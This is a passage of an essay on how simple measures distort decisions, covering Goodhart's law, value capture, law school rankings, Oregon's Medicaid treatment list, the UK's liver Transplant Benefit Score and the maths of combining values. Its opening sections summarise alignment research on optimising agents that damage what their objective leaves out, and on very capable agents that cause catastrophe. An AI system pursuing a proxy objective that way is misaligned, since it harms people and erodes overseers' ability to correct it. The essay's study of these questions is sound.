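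Errors in measurement can also make a score dangerous. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error, and shows that the strength of the law depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the council scores thousands of computer-generated layouts and builds the one with the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is weak. If huge errors are more common than a bell curve allows, the winning layout may be the one with the largest error in its score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes cases where raising the score further becomes useless from cases where it becomes harmful, and finds that harm becomes more likely as extreme errors grow more common relative to extreme values of the goal. Testing the score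 on fifty ordinary layouts would not tell the council which case it was in, because the sample would probably include no extreme layouts.

### Limiting the software or changing the score

A poor objective may do little harm when the system pursuing it is weak. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They describe conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a very capable agent is likely to cause a catastrophe, and they show that limiting an agent's abilities by the right amount can produce good results. Software that could move only four units would have served the town that started with 8 units in its parks well. However, their mathematics concerns systems far more powerful than a council's budgeting tool, and the council cannot use it to work out how much optimisation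 is too much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other remedies. One is to stop the software from changing anything the score leaves out. If it has to leave parks at 4 units, it can only divide the other 8 between health and housing, so any rise in the score is a real improvement. But the council would need to list everything it wants to protect, and it may have left some things out of the score because nobody thought of them.

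The other remedy is to keep changing the score. When parks are down to 2 units, an extra unit does more good there than anywhere else, so the council should start counting parks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly switching the score to the attributes that currently matter most can steadily improve outcomes, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot can be wasteful, it might ruin a park for a trivial gain in the score, and the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

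Someone has to notice that the parks are getting worse, and care. A council that had come to judge itself by the score would consider a rise from 2.77 to 3.22 a success.

### Value capture

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people come to care less about what a simple measure leaves out. By Nguyen's definition, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit and usually simplified version of some value, and that version, unadjusted, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. A relative of his took a long European holiday with two friends who wore fitness trackers. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were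 more important than art or friendship.

He does not count every use of a metric as value capture. Someone may aim for a daily number of steps, stop after a few months to ask whether she feels any better, and give up the target if she doesn't. She remains in control of the proxy. A student who wants to campaign for immigration reform may look up law school rankings because a famous school would give her influence, and then choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better. She uses the ranking as information. A jazz lover who first learned what to listen for from a friend and then developed her own tastes hasn't been captured either. But value capture can be entirely voluntary. Many people buy a fitness tracker because they want to adopt its targets as their own.

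This kind of capture can also be hard to see from the outside. An academic may sincerely say that she values truth and understanding, but judge her articles only by how often other people cite them. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric changes how she applies her values but not how she describes them. Similarly, a council might keep promising healthy and sociable neighbourhoods in its published strategy for years after its committees stopped asking about anything except hospital visits.

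Groups can be captured, which matters for collective decisions. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index published its ranking of countries with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may have been captured by the number, or they may have wanted the prestige of a high place, which is a less concrete reward.

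Nguyen thinks captured values do harm because they fit people badly, not because they come from other people, as everyone's values do. People discover which goals suit them by living with those goals for a while. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them gracefully, which made him happy. An institution can't let each person adjust its metric in this way, because the metric has to mean the same thing everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. Land in England was once measured in hides, and a hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only people who knew the area could tell how big it should be. Distant officials could work with acres much more easily, but the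 number of acres didn't show how many people the land could feed.

A group can lose subtle values even when it sets its own targets, a problem Nguyen calls value swamping. In a slightly fictionalised story from his own university, he joined an effort to defend the humanities departments from budget cuts. The group settled on raising the number of humanities posts by 5 per cent and the representation of people of colour among the staff by 20 per cent. He would also have liked to press for creative work and a variety of intellectual interests, but the group needed targets that a changing set of representatives could track for years. Letting residents choose the metric may therefore not be enough, because they could still lose whatever they had no way to count.

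He proposes "value federalism". Countries make some laws nationally and leave others to states or cities, and he thinks people should likewise pursue some values at a large scale and others in a small community or alone. For instance, a government could set a national vaccination target and let each town decide what makes a good park. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify which values belong at which level, and people will disagree about that too. Values tailored to a neighbourhood's residents can also include narrow ideas about who should live there.

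### Law schools and their ranking

Nguyen relies heavily on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools in the late 1980s. For their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Espeland and Sauder interviewed more than 200 people, including students, deans and other administrators, and read online discussions among applicants.

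Before the rankings, applicants read about a school's mission, talked to people who knew the school or visited it. Some schools specialised in academic research, others in corporate law, and some were devoted to serving poor communities nearby. Choosing between them made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to become. After the rankings appeared, most applicants chose mainly by rank. A school that spent its money on something the formula left out would drop down the list, and donations and student interest would soon fall. Nguyen reports that Espeland and Sauder found that most schools gave up their distinctive missions and concentrated on what the formula counted, especially the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. Schools moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some put students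 with weaker scores into part-time courses, because the formula counted only full-time students at the time.

Nguyen distinguishes the administrators from the applicants. A dean might believe as firmly as ever in free legal advice for poor tenants and still cut the programme because a lower rank would hurt the school too much. She is responding to a bad incentive, and a better formula would free her to do what she already wants. Many applicants, though, seemed to care about the rank itself. They assumed that they should go to the "best" school and that the magazine's ranking identified it, so changing the formula would only change which number they cared about.

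The evidence that schools changed is stronger than the evidence that applicants were captured. An applicant who writes that she must get into a top-ten school may be thinking of employers who read the same list, and people who post on such forums may be unusually anxious about rank. There was also no comparison group of similar law schools without a ranking, so it is difficult to separate the magazine's influence from other changes in legal education. Still, the deans said they made many of their decisions because of the ranking, and some, such as moving students into part-time courses, make little sense without it.

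A ranked list also makes small differences look large. Two schools with almost identical total scores may be several places apart. Deans had to explain to worried graduates why their school had fallen, even though hardly anything about it had changed.

For decades, deans and students could do little about the formula. In 2022 Yale's law school, then ranked first, announced that it would stop supplying data, and Harvard's and several others followed. The magazine revised its formula but kept ranking the schools that had left. Changing the formula took pressure from some of the most powerful institutions in American law.

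### The case for common measures

Many people who defend common measures know all this and think the alternatives are worse. A government saves lives with crash barriers, vaccines and limits on pollution. If each department judges its own programmes by its own standards, one may spend millions to prevent a death while another turns down a programme that would prevent one for a few thousand. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, Tammy Tengs and John Graham (1996) estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective of 185 American programmes could have saved roughly twice as many lives, or about 60,000 more each year. The figure relies on cost estimates of mixed quality and ignores who would have benefited. But even if it is several times too high, refusing to compare programmes leads to thousands of preventable deaths, which are easy to overlook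 because nobody can tell which people would have been saved.

A published formula also gives people something specific to challenge. If the council's score leaves out parks, a resident can see that in the formula and demand an explanation at a meeting. If the committee says only that it considered all relevant factors, she can't tell whether it ignored parks, or gave them great weight last year and none this year.

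Common measures can protect people who lack connections. When officials decide each case on its merits, applicants who write good letters and know whom to call tend to do well. Porter argues that calculation spread in public life largely where officials had to justify themselves to outsiders who did not trust them. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers developed cost-benefit analysis under pressure from powerful opponents of its dams. Nguyen uses school grades to show how institutions strip away detail for their own convenience, and he is right that a teacher's written comments tell us more about a pupil. But a stranger can understand a pupil's grades without knowing the school, while glowing comments help most when the reader knows the teacher. Similar reasoning has encouraged doctors to use scores when they allocate scarce organs, such as donated livers in the United Kingdom.

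Finally, Nguyen concedes that large groups may need a shared number to act together at all. For goals such as cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, he says, the benefits of a precise, common target may outweigh the loss of local detail. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a country loses little local knowledge by counting its emissions in tonnes. It would lose much more by accepting a common measure of good music or a good family, and he sees little benefit in doing so.

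These arguments support having a common measure, but none of them requires a group to consider only that measure. The council could calculate its score and overrule it whenever the result looked wrong. But if councillors may overrule the score whenever they like, one of them can do so to help a friend. Giving them more freedom to overrule it therefore weakens the protection it offers against abuses like this.

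### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1990 the state of Oregon tried to rank almost all of medicine by a single formula. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for poor people, then covered only some of the state's poor. Oregon had stopped paying for most organ transplants in 1987, and a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died while his family was trying to raise the money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, pointed out that the state was already rationing care by leaving many people uninsured. Under a law passed in 1989, Oregon would insure everyone below the poverty line but pay for fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the state could afford to pay.

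The commission's first list, in May 1990, contained more than 1,600 pairs of a medical condition and a treatment for it. The formula was:

priority number = cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Treatments with lower numbers ranked higher on the list. Net benefit was the difference the treatment made to a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Doctors estimated how patients would fare with and without each treatment. In telephone interviews, about 1,000 residents rated how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations.

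David Hadorn (1991), in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, gave the figures behind four of the entries.

| Treatment | Net benefit | Years | Cost | Place on list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 377 |

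People were appalled that the list ranked surgery for ectopic pregnancy just below a dental cap, and treatment for appendicitis just below a splint for a sore jaw. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo implants outside the womb, and the woman may bleed to death without treatment. Appendicitis can also kill. The commissioners disliked the list as much as anyone and soon abandoned it.

The formula had worked as they had specified. The cost of one operation for ectopic pregnancy would pay for about 105 tooth caps. Each cap was worth 0.32 of a year in full health (0.08 × 4), so 105 caps were worth about 34 years. The operation was also worth about 34 years (0.71 × 48). The legislature might have paid for both, so their being next to each other on the list did not mean that the state had to choose between them. But if money had run short, there would have been no reason under the formula to save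 the woman before capping teeth.

Defenders of cost-effectiveness analysis blamed poor data and treatment categories that were too broad. Better data would certainly have helped. If the benefit of a tooth cap were 0.008, its priority number would be ten times higher and it would drop far down the list. Hadorn thought the more basic problem was that the formula left out the "rule of rescue", the strong duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. Someone who thinks that no number of aching teeth could outweigh a life will object to the formula however accurate its data are, because under the formula a large enough number of aching teeth always outweighs a life.

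For its 1991 list, the commission put 709 pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories by judgement, drawing on public meetings around the state. Treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery came first, and those that did little or no good came last. Within each category, the expected benefit to patients mattered far more than cost. The commissioners then moved individual treatments by hand when their rankings looked unreasonable. Surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy rose close to the top. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 items.

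The plan needed federal approval, which the administration of President George H. W. Bush refused in 1992, arguing that the ratings from the telephone survey valued a disabled person's life less than that of someone without a disability. Many of the people interviewed had never lived with the conditions they were rating. If they rated using a wheelchair as very bad, a treatment that saved a wheelchair user's life would appear to do less good than one that saved somebody who could walk. Oregon removed the ratings, the federal government approved the plan in 1993, and the plan began the following year.

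By Nguyen's definition, the commissioners were never captured. They judged the ranking against everything else they cared about and rejected it, which is how he thinks people ought to treat a proxy. Defenders of common measures can also cite Oregon. Nobody had ever published a list of the people the old system left uninsured, but the ranking was published, so the public found its absurdities within weeks, and people could debate disability because the ratings were written down.

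Oregon's corrections made its ranking less consistent. When Tengs and colleagues (1996) compared the state's later ranking with published estimates of cost-effectiveness, they found no clear relationship. The commissioners' judgement had replaced the formula, and the public meetings that informed it had attracted many health workers but few of the poor people whom the plan would cover. Jonathan Oberlander, Theodore Marmor and Lawrence Jacobs (2001), in *Rationing Medical Care*, estimated that the list also saved only about 2 per cent of the programme's costs over its first five years. Oregon did insure many more people, but it paid for them largely with new revenue and cheaper ways of organising care. Legislators found it hard to remove treatments once everybody could see the cutoff for coverage.

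## What did a single benefit score do to liver allocation in the United Kingdom?

Oregon's formula ranked treatments, and the commission dropped it almost at once. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a formula to rank patients for many of its donated livers. It produces a Transplant Benefit Score, an estimate of how much longer a particular patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. The formula is a survival model that statisticians fitted to the records of past patients, not a modern learning system, and it changes only when somebody updates it.

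In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the score "AI" only in a loose sense, meaning that its formula came from data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work through in their heads. One reader objected even to that, because the underlying method, Cox regression, is a standard statistical technique. Whatever we call it, the score turns a choice between people into a comparison of numbers, and its results are on record.

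### Need, utility and benefit

Before the national scheme, the local transplant centre received the first offer of a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme. The centre looked for patients of the right size and blood group and chose the sickest. Officials planning the national scheme considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains on its website.

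Allocating by need means treating the sickest patients first, so that as few people as possible die waiting. Doctors can predict fairly well who is about to die, but the sickest patients may not live as long after surgery as others would. Allocating by utility means choosing whoever will live longest with the new liver. This tends to pass over the sickest, and survival after surgery is hard to predict. Allocating by benefit means choosing the person whose life the transplant would extend the most.

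Each of these goals can favour a different patient. For example, one patient might die within a month without a transplant but live six years with one, a second might live four years without and fifteen with, and a third might live one year without and thirteen with. The liver would go to the first patient under need, to the second under utility, and to the third under benefit, because the third would gain twelve years, compared with eleven for the second and about six for the first.

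Officials chose to allocate livers by benefit after a simulation compared it with need and utility. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe building one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received livers under each approach, with patients whose records they had not used to build the models. Benefit came out best when they compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life.

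*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* adds that the UK judges such schemes by survival from the day a patient joins the list. This is a sensible precaution, because a scheme judged only by survival after surgery could look good by avoiding the sickest patients. But the choice of measures had already settled part of the ethical question. A scheme that relieved the worst symptoms or shortened the longest waits would have got no credit in the simulation unless it also saved lives. Most countries, including Australia, have traditionally ranked patients by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

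### How the score works

The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Cox regression starts from a baseline survival curve, which gives the share of patients still alive at each point in time. It then turns a patient's details into a multiplier for the baseline risk of death. If the baseline share at time *t* is S₀(*t*) and the patient's multiplier is *k*, the patient's chance of being alive at *t* is S₀(*t*) raised to the power *k*. For example, if 80 per cent of baseline patients survive a year, someone with twice the risk has a 64 per cent chance of doing so (0.8²).

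Adding up a patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period. The system does this twice and subtracts:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

A score cannot exceed 1,826, the number of days in five years. A patient's score changes with each liver because it depends partly on the donor. The system offers each liver to the patient with the highest score in the country, and if that patient's doctors decline it, the next patient gets the offer.

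The score applies only to livers from donors who died after brain injuries, about half of all donated livers. If the donor died because their heart stopped, doctors at the nearest centre choose the recipient. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs have separate priority.

The designers also provided for "variant syndromes", conditions that justify a transplant but fit the survival calculation badly. One patient on this list itched so badly that they could hardly sleep. The system randomly assigns about one liver in ten to this group and ranks its members by waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) counts 491 such livers out of 4,910. Reserving a share is crude, but it protects these patients without requiring anyone to weigh symptoms such as itching against days of life.

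### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues report that significantly fewer patients died waiting in the scheme's first two years than before. Patients also survived significantly longer after joining the list, and survival after surgery did not get worse. The last two results matter because the scheme could have reduced deaths on the list merely by giving livers to patients who then died soon after surgery.

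The later record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant tracks the share of adults who die or become too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining it. This share was 10 to 11 per cent in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. The worst year does not show that the score had stopped working, because the covid pandemic disrupted the scheme and the number of available livers also affects these figures.

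The score may not have produced all of the improvement in the good years, because the UK moved from regional to national offering at the same time. That change alone could have sent more livers to very sick patients in areas that had been short of them. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that it explains much of the gain, along with better prediction of who would die on the waiting list. Allen and colleagues' simulation is useful here because it compared different rules on the same patients, but it can't show how doctors would behave under each rule.

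### Why older patients score higher

In 2023 the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before the scheme, the gap was about 40 days for people aged 26 to 39, according to Personnel Today, which cited the BBC's figures.

Attia and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the benefit score itself favoured older people. They took blood results and ages from patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between December 2002 and November 2023, filled out these records with representative synthetic data, and calculated each patient's benefit score. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. To qualify, patients normally need a score of at least 49 on UKELD, the UK's measure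 of how ill they are, which is based on a few blood markers.

| Median for each group | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's median score was almost twice the younger group's, although the two groups' livers were equally diseased according to UKELD and two measures that foreign transplant programmes use. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60. The American and continental European programmes that Attia and colleagues examined did not prioritise patients by age.

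Nearly all of the difference comes from the predictions about life without a transplant. In the table, the age groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant, but by only 26 days in predicted survival with one. The scheme's officials chose benefit over need partly to account for how long people live after surgery, but this hardly affects the comparison between these age groups. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need.

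The study modelled scores for patients from one unit, partly with synthetic data, so it does not show how many real patients lost an offer because of their age. Some public claims went further than the evidence. The *Financial Times* quoted a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, as saying that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. In its reply, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, NHS Blood and Transplant said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years. Another 285, about two-thirds of all recipients in that age group, had received them by other routes.

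### Decades beyond the limit

Suppose a donor liver would suit either a 65-year-old woman or a 30-year-old man. The five-year figures below are close to the medians in Attia and colleagues' study, and the others are invented.

| Expected years of life | Woman, 65 | Man, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years, with transplant | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Next 5 years, without | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| **Gain over 5 years** | **3.7** | **1.9** |
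| Next 10 years, with transplant | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Next 10 years, without | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| **Gain over 10 years** | **7.3** | **5.5** |
| Whole life, with transplant | 14 | 30 |
| Whole life, without | 0.7 | 3 |
| **Gain over whole life** | **13.3** | **27** |

The woman gets the liver because she gains almost twice as much as the man over five years, although he gains about twice as much as she does over their whole lives. The five-year limit leaves out more than 25 years of his life with a transplant and less than ten of hers. She would still come out ahead with a ten-year limit.

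A patient group had warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It objected to counting only the life gained over five years, and to making young adults compete directly with older patients. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the warning, found no mention of this effect in a 2024 paper by the scheme's developers, although the paper did discuss the five-year limit.

Leaving years of life out of a score can do damage, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts, but here the omitted years belong to particular people. The woman is also in far greater danger this year. Someone who thinks the liver should go to whoever would die first may agree with the score's result while rejecting the calculation behind it.

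### The goal, the time limit and the predictions

Choosing benefit over need does not explain why older patients come first. A scheme based on need would also favour them if they really would die sooner without a transplant, and benefit measured over whole lifetimes would usually favour the young. The choice does explain why the score gives no weight to suffering. The score counts only days of life gained, and a patient who could survive for years in misery has fewer days to gain than one who is about to die. The choice also explains why nobody gets credit for being young. Many people feel that a death at 30 is worse than a death at 65 because the younger person has had less life, and counting days cannot settle that claim about fairness.

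The time limit explains why the man's later decades don't count. It also explains why predicted survival after a transplant is so similar at different ages, because most recipients of any age live for most of the next five years. It does not explain why predicted survival without a transplant is 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones, since both figures are well below the limit.

Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data could make those predictions inaccurate. This might happen because doctors under the old system gave livers to the sickest patients first. Statisticians could never observe how long those patients would have lived without a transplant, so they had to estimate it from people who stayed on the list. If the sickest young and old patients received transplants at different rates, the estimates for the two groups could be wrong by different amounts.

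The predictions may be right despite the equal UKELD scores, because UKELD measures the state of the liver, and a 65-year-old may be frailer than a 30-year-old with the same blood results. To check the predictions, statisticians would need to compare predicted and actual deaths at each age, allowing for patients who left the list because they got a liver.

With everything else equal, the score predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer on the waiting list than patients without cancer. Cancer patients rarely got livers through the score during its first three years, not counting the period when it was suspended because of covid. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the fault arose because the developers had fitted separate models to cancer and non-cancer patients, using different sources of data. Nobody could see the fault by inspecting either model's coefficients, but it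 became obvious when researchers changed only whether an imaginary patient had cancer. A reader of their essay pointed to a reply in *The Lancet* arguing that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify giving some of them lower priority, but not predicting that cancer prolongs a patient's life.

Officials revised the model's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, they also set the factor for whether the patient was in hospital to zero, although it had been statistically significant. A revision like this can correct a bad prediction without changing the goal or the five-year limit.

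### What patients asked for

In April 2025 seven patient organisations responded jointly to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) sets out their requests. The charity helps people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often affects young adults. The seven organisations acknowledged that fewer people were dying on the waiting list.

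The charities asked for the scheme to give higher priority to patients whose quality of life was poor while they waited. One patient, who had the operation at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa. Others reported thoughts of suicide. Oregon had used quality of life differently, ranking a treatment lower if patients' quality of life after it was poor. Under the charities' proposal, a disabled patient could still lose out if the scheme treated her disability as a reason to expect less from the transplant.

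They asked officials to review how much weight the calculation gives to age and, now that longer records exist, to consider counting years gained beyond the first five. They also wanted independent experts to check the formula, and NHS Blood and Transplant to explain it in terms patients could follow. They said the weight of each variable was unclear and that secrecy could damage patients' trust in their doctors.

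Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient interviewed by the *Financial Times*, discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how much age affected the result without needing to understand Cox regression. Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) that a transparent algorithm lets patients and clinicians understand the basis of a decision.

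### The officials' reasons

The developers chose five years because longer records were not readily available. This was reasonable in 2018, but the reason weakens each year as more patients pass the five-year mark. Officials told the BBC that difficult decisions were unavoidable and that the system was saving lives. About 700 people were then on the list, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year, so moving one patient up could lead to another's death.

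The British Liver Trust, which was helping with the review, explains that waiting time does not count for most patients because research shows it doesn't help to achieve need, utility or benefit. This addresses the argument that counting waiting time would save lives, but not the view that three years of waiting in itself gives a person a claim, because none of the three goals includes such a claim.

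The charities conceded that quality of life is hard to compare across liver diseases, and the review committee found few validated tools for measuring it in this setting. If patients could gain priority by describing their symptoms more forcefully, the scheme might place confident patients ahead of those who were suffering more.

### What the review recommended

The review committee had planned to report by summer 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations to charities and the public on 23 September. Six days later, PSC Support's *NLOS* response described several of them from a draft of the report:

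- Age should not enter the revised scheme as an "unadjusted variable".
- A score based on need should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.
- Patients with cancer and variant syndromes should join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

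The draft would therefore answer all three of the charities' main complaints by moving from benefit back towards need. It could still disadvantage young patients if the new score predicts that they will survive longer without a transplant, which is probably why the treatment of age matters so much. Dropping age from the score would remove older patients' advantage, but if they are in fact closer to death, more of them might then die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues prefer better data or a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients roughly in line with what society considers fair. Another option is to weight need and benefit explicitly, as the American lung allocation score did.

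In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were examining the likely impact of the recommendations. Manas (2025) then announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement its conclusions. Rowe co-authored both of Attia's papers.

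There is no sign that a new score is in use yet. The committee's final report does not appear to be public, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, an undated official page, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the current system. The delay worries PSC Support because the draft report acknowledged that officials had failed to implement changes agreed more than five years earlier. Until a new system has proved fair, the charity wants local doctors to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped. That discretion has let doctors help some patients whom the score ranks low.

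## Can a formula combine several values into one ranking?

The UK's liver score counts days of life, so a patient's misery while she waits adds nothing to it. Officials could add points for misery, but they would then have to decide how many points equal a month of life. Every formula that combines several values contains decisions like this, though some make them easier to see than others.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

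The usual method, scalarisation, turns several objectives into one number, most often with a weighted sum like the one that compared the clinic with the park. Suppose the council has decided to build homes on its empty site and is comparing two plans. Plan A fills the site with flats and scores 9 out of 10 for shelter and 2 for green space. Plan B puts fewer flats around a garden and scores 5 for shelter and 6 for green space. If shelter has a weight of *w* and green space has a weight of 1 − *w*, A's total is 2 + 7*w* and B's is 6 − *w*.

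With a weight of 0.45 on shelter, B wins by 5.55 to 5.15. With a weight of 0.55, A wins by 5.85 to 5.45.

A weight also means little until we know the units. If a surveyor scored green space out of 20, A would get 4 and B would get 12. With the same weight of 0.55 on shelter, B would now win by 8.15 to 6.75, even though nobody's opinion of green space had changed.

The council can rule out some plans without using any weights. Plan C scores 4 for shelter and 5 for green space, which is worse than B on both, so the council can drop it. A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, because moving from either one to the other gives up some shelter or some green space. The philosopher Wang (2025) describes a real use of this method in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States and recorded the deaths, regional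 differences in access and distances livers travelled under each. They identified the policies that did worse than others on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that such methods only delay the need to put the values on one scale. That is true if the council must produce a single ranking. But the delay is useful, because councillors who compare A and B side by side can see how much green space they would give up for the extra flats.

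They may also find a better plan. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, someone who refines their view of the options has some chance of finding one that is at least as good as the others on every value and better on at least one. If an architect could put a large garden on the roof of A, the new plan might score 9 and 6, and the council would not need to weigh shelter against green space. The proof shows only that the chance is above zero, and many sites have no such plan.

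A weighted sum can also miss part of the frontier. Plan D scores 6.5 for shelter and 3.5 for green space. Neither A nor B beats it on both values, so it belongs on the frontier, but no weight ranks it first. B has a higher total than D at every weight up to 0.5, and A has a higher total at every weight from 0.5 upwards. Software that searched by trying different weights would never show D to the council, even if many residents wanted something between the two extremes.

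### Counting values like votes

Suppose a council is choosing among three designs and cares about shelter, green space and wheelchair access. If it distrusts weights, it might rank the designs on each value and use only those rankings.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Tower | Terrace | Courtyard |
| Green space | Terrace | Courtyard | Tower |
| Wheelchair access | Courtyard | Tower | Terrace |

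The tower beats the terrace on shelter and access, the terrace beats the courtyard on shelter and green space, and the courtyard beats the tower on green space and access. If the council prefers whichever of two plans does better on most of the values, its preferences will form a circle. This can happen to one councillor deciding alone, since the circle comes from her three values and not from disagreement with her colleagues.

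In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority rule is not the only method with this kind of problem. He was writing about voters, but the proof works just as well for criteria that rank options. If there are at least three options and a limited number of criteria, no rule based only on the criteria's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- Whatever rankings the criteria give, the rule produces a complete overall ranking with no circles.
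- If every criterion puts one plan above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two plans depends only on how each criterion orders those two, so adding or removing a third plan makes no difference.
- No single criterion overrides all the others in every comparison.

Majority rule can produce circular rankings. The council could avoid them by giving each plan points for coming first or second on each value, but then a third plan that it would never build can change which of the other two wins. The council could also let shelter decide every comparison and use green space only to break ties, but that would violate the last condition.

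That condition is much more convincing for voters than for values. A resident whose vote never counts has a complaint, but always ranking fire safety above beauty is not unfair to beauty. The council could also question the requirement that the rule handle every possible set of rankings, because it has only one site and one set of rankings. A company selling planning software to hundreds of councils could not make that objection, because its software would have to handle many different sets.

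The usual way to avoid the impossibility is to give the rule more information than rankings. Because a weighted sum uses the sizes of the differences between scores, it never produces a circle, respects unanimity, compares any two plans without regard to a third, and lets every value count. However, Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility returns if we can compare differences within each criterion but not between criteria. To add the scores up, the council has to say how many points of green space make up for a lost point of shelter.

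That is an exchange rate, and many pluralists deny that there is a correct one. Arrow's theorem shows that if the council agrees with them and uses only rankings, it will have to accept circles, gaps in the ranking or one of the other faults. The theorem does not show that the pluralists are right.

### Adding or multiplying

Even when everyone accepts the scores, the council has to choose how to combine them. Suppose one plan gives the north side of town 10 units of benefit and the south side 1, and another gives each side 5. The first plan ranks higher if the council adds the scores (11 to 10), but the second ranks higher if it multiplies them (25 to 10).

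Adding scores gives each unit of benefit the same weight whoever gets it, while multiplying them gives each doubling the same weight, so raising one side from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising the other from 5 to 10. Multiplying therefore favours plans that leave nobody with very little. It also works without a common unit, because measuring the south's benefits in different units would multiply both plans' products by the same amount. But the scores need a meaningful zero. If officials added 10 to every score for the south, the products would be 110 and 75, and the first plan would win.

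Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule people prefer. They asked Americans to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. The savings from the first proposal have the larger sum, but those from the second have a far larger product. Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life.

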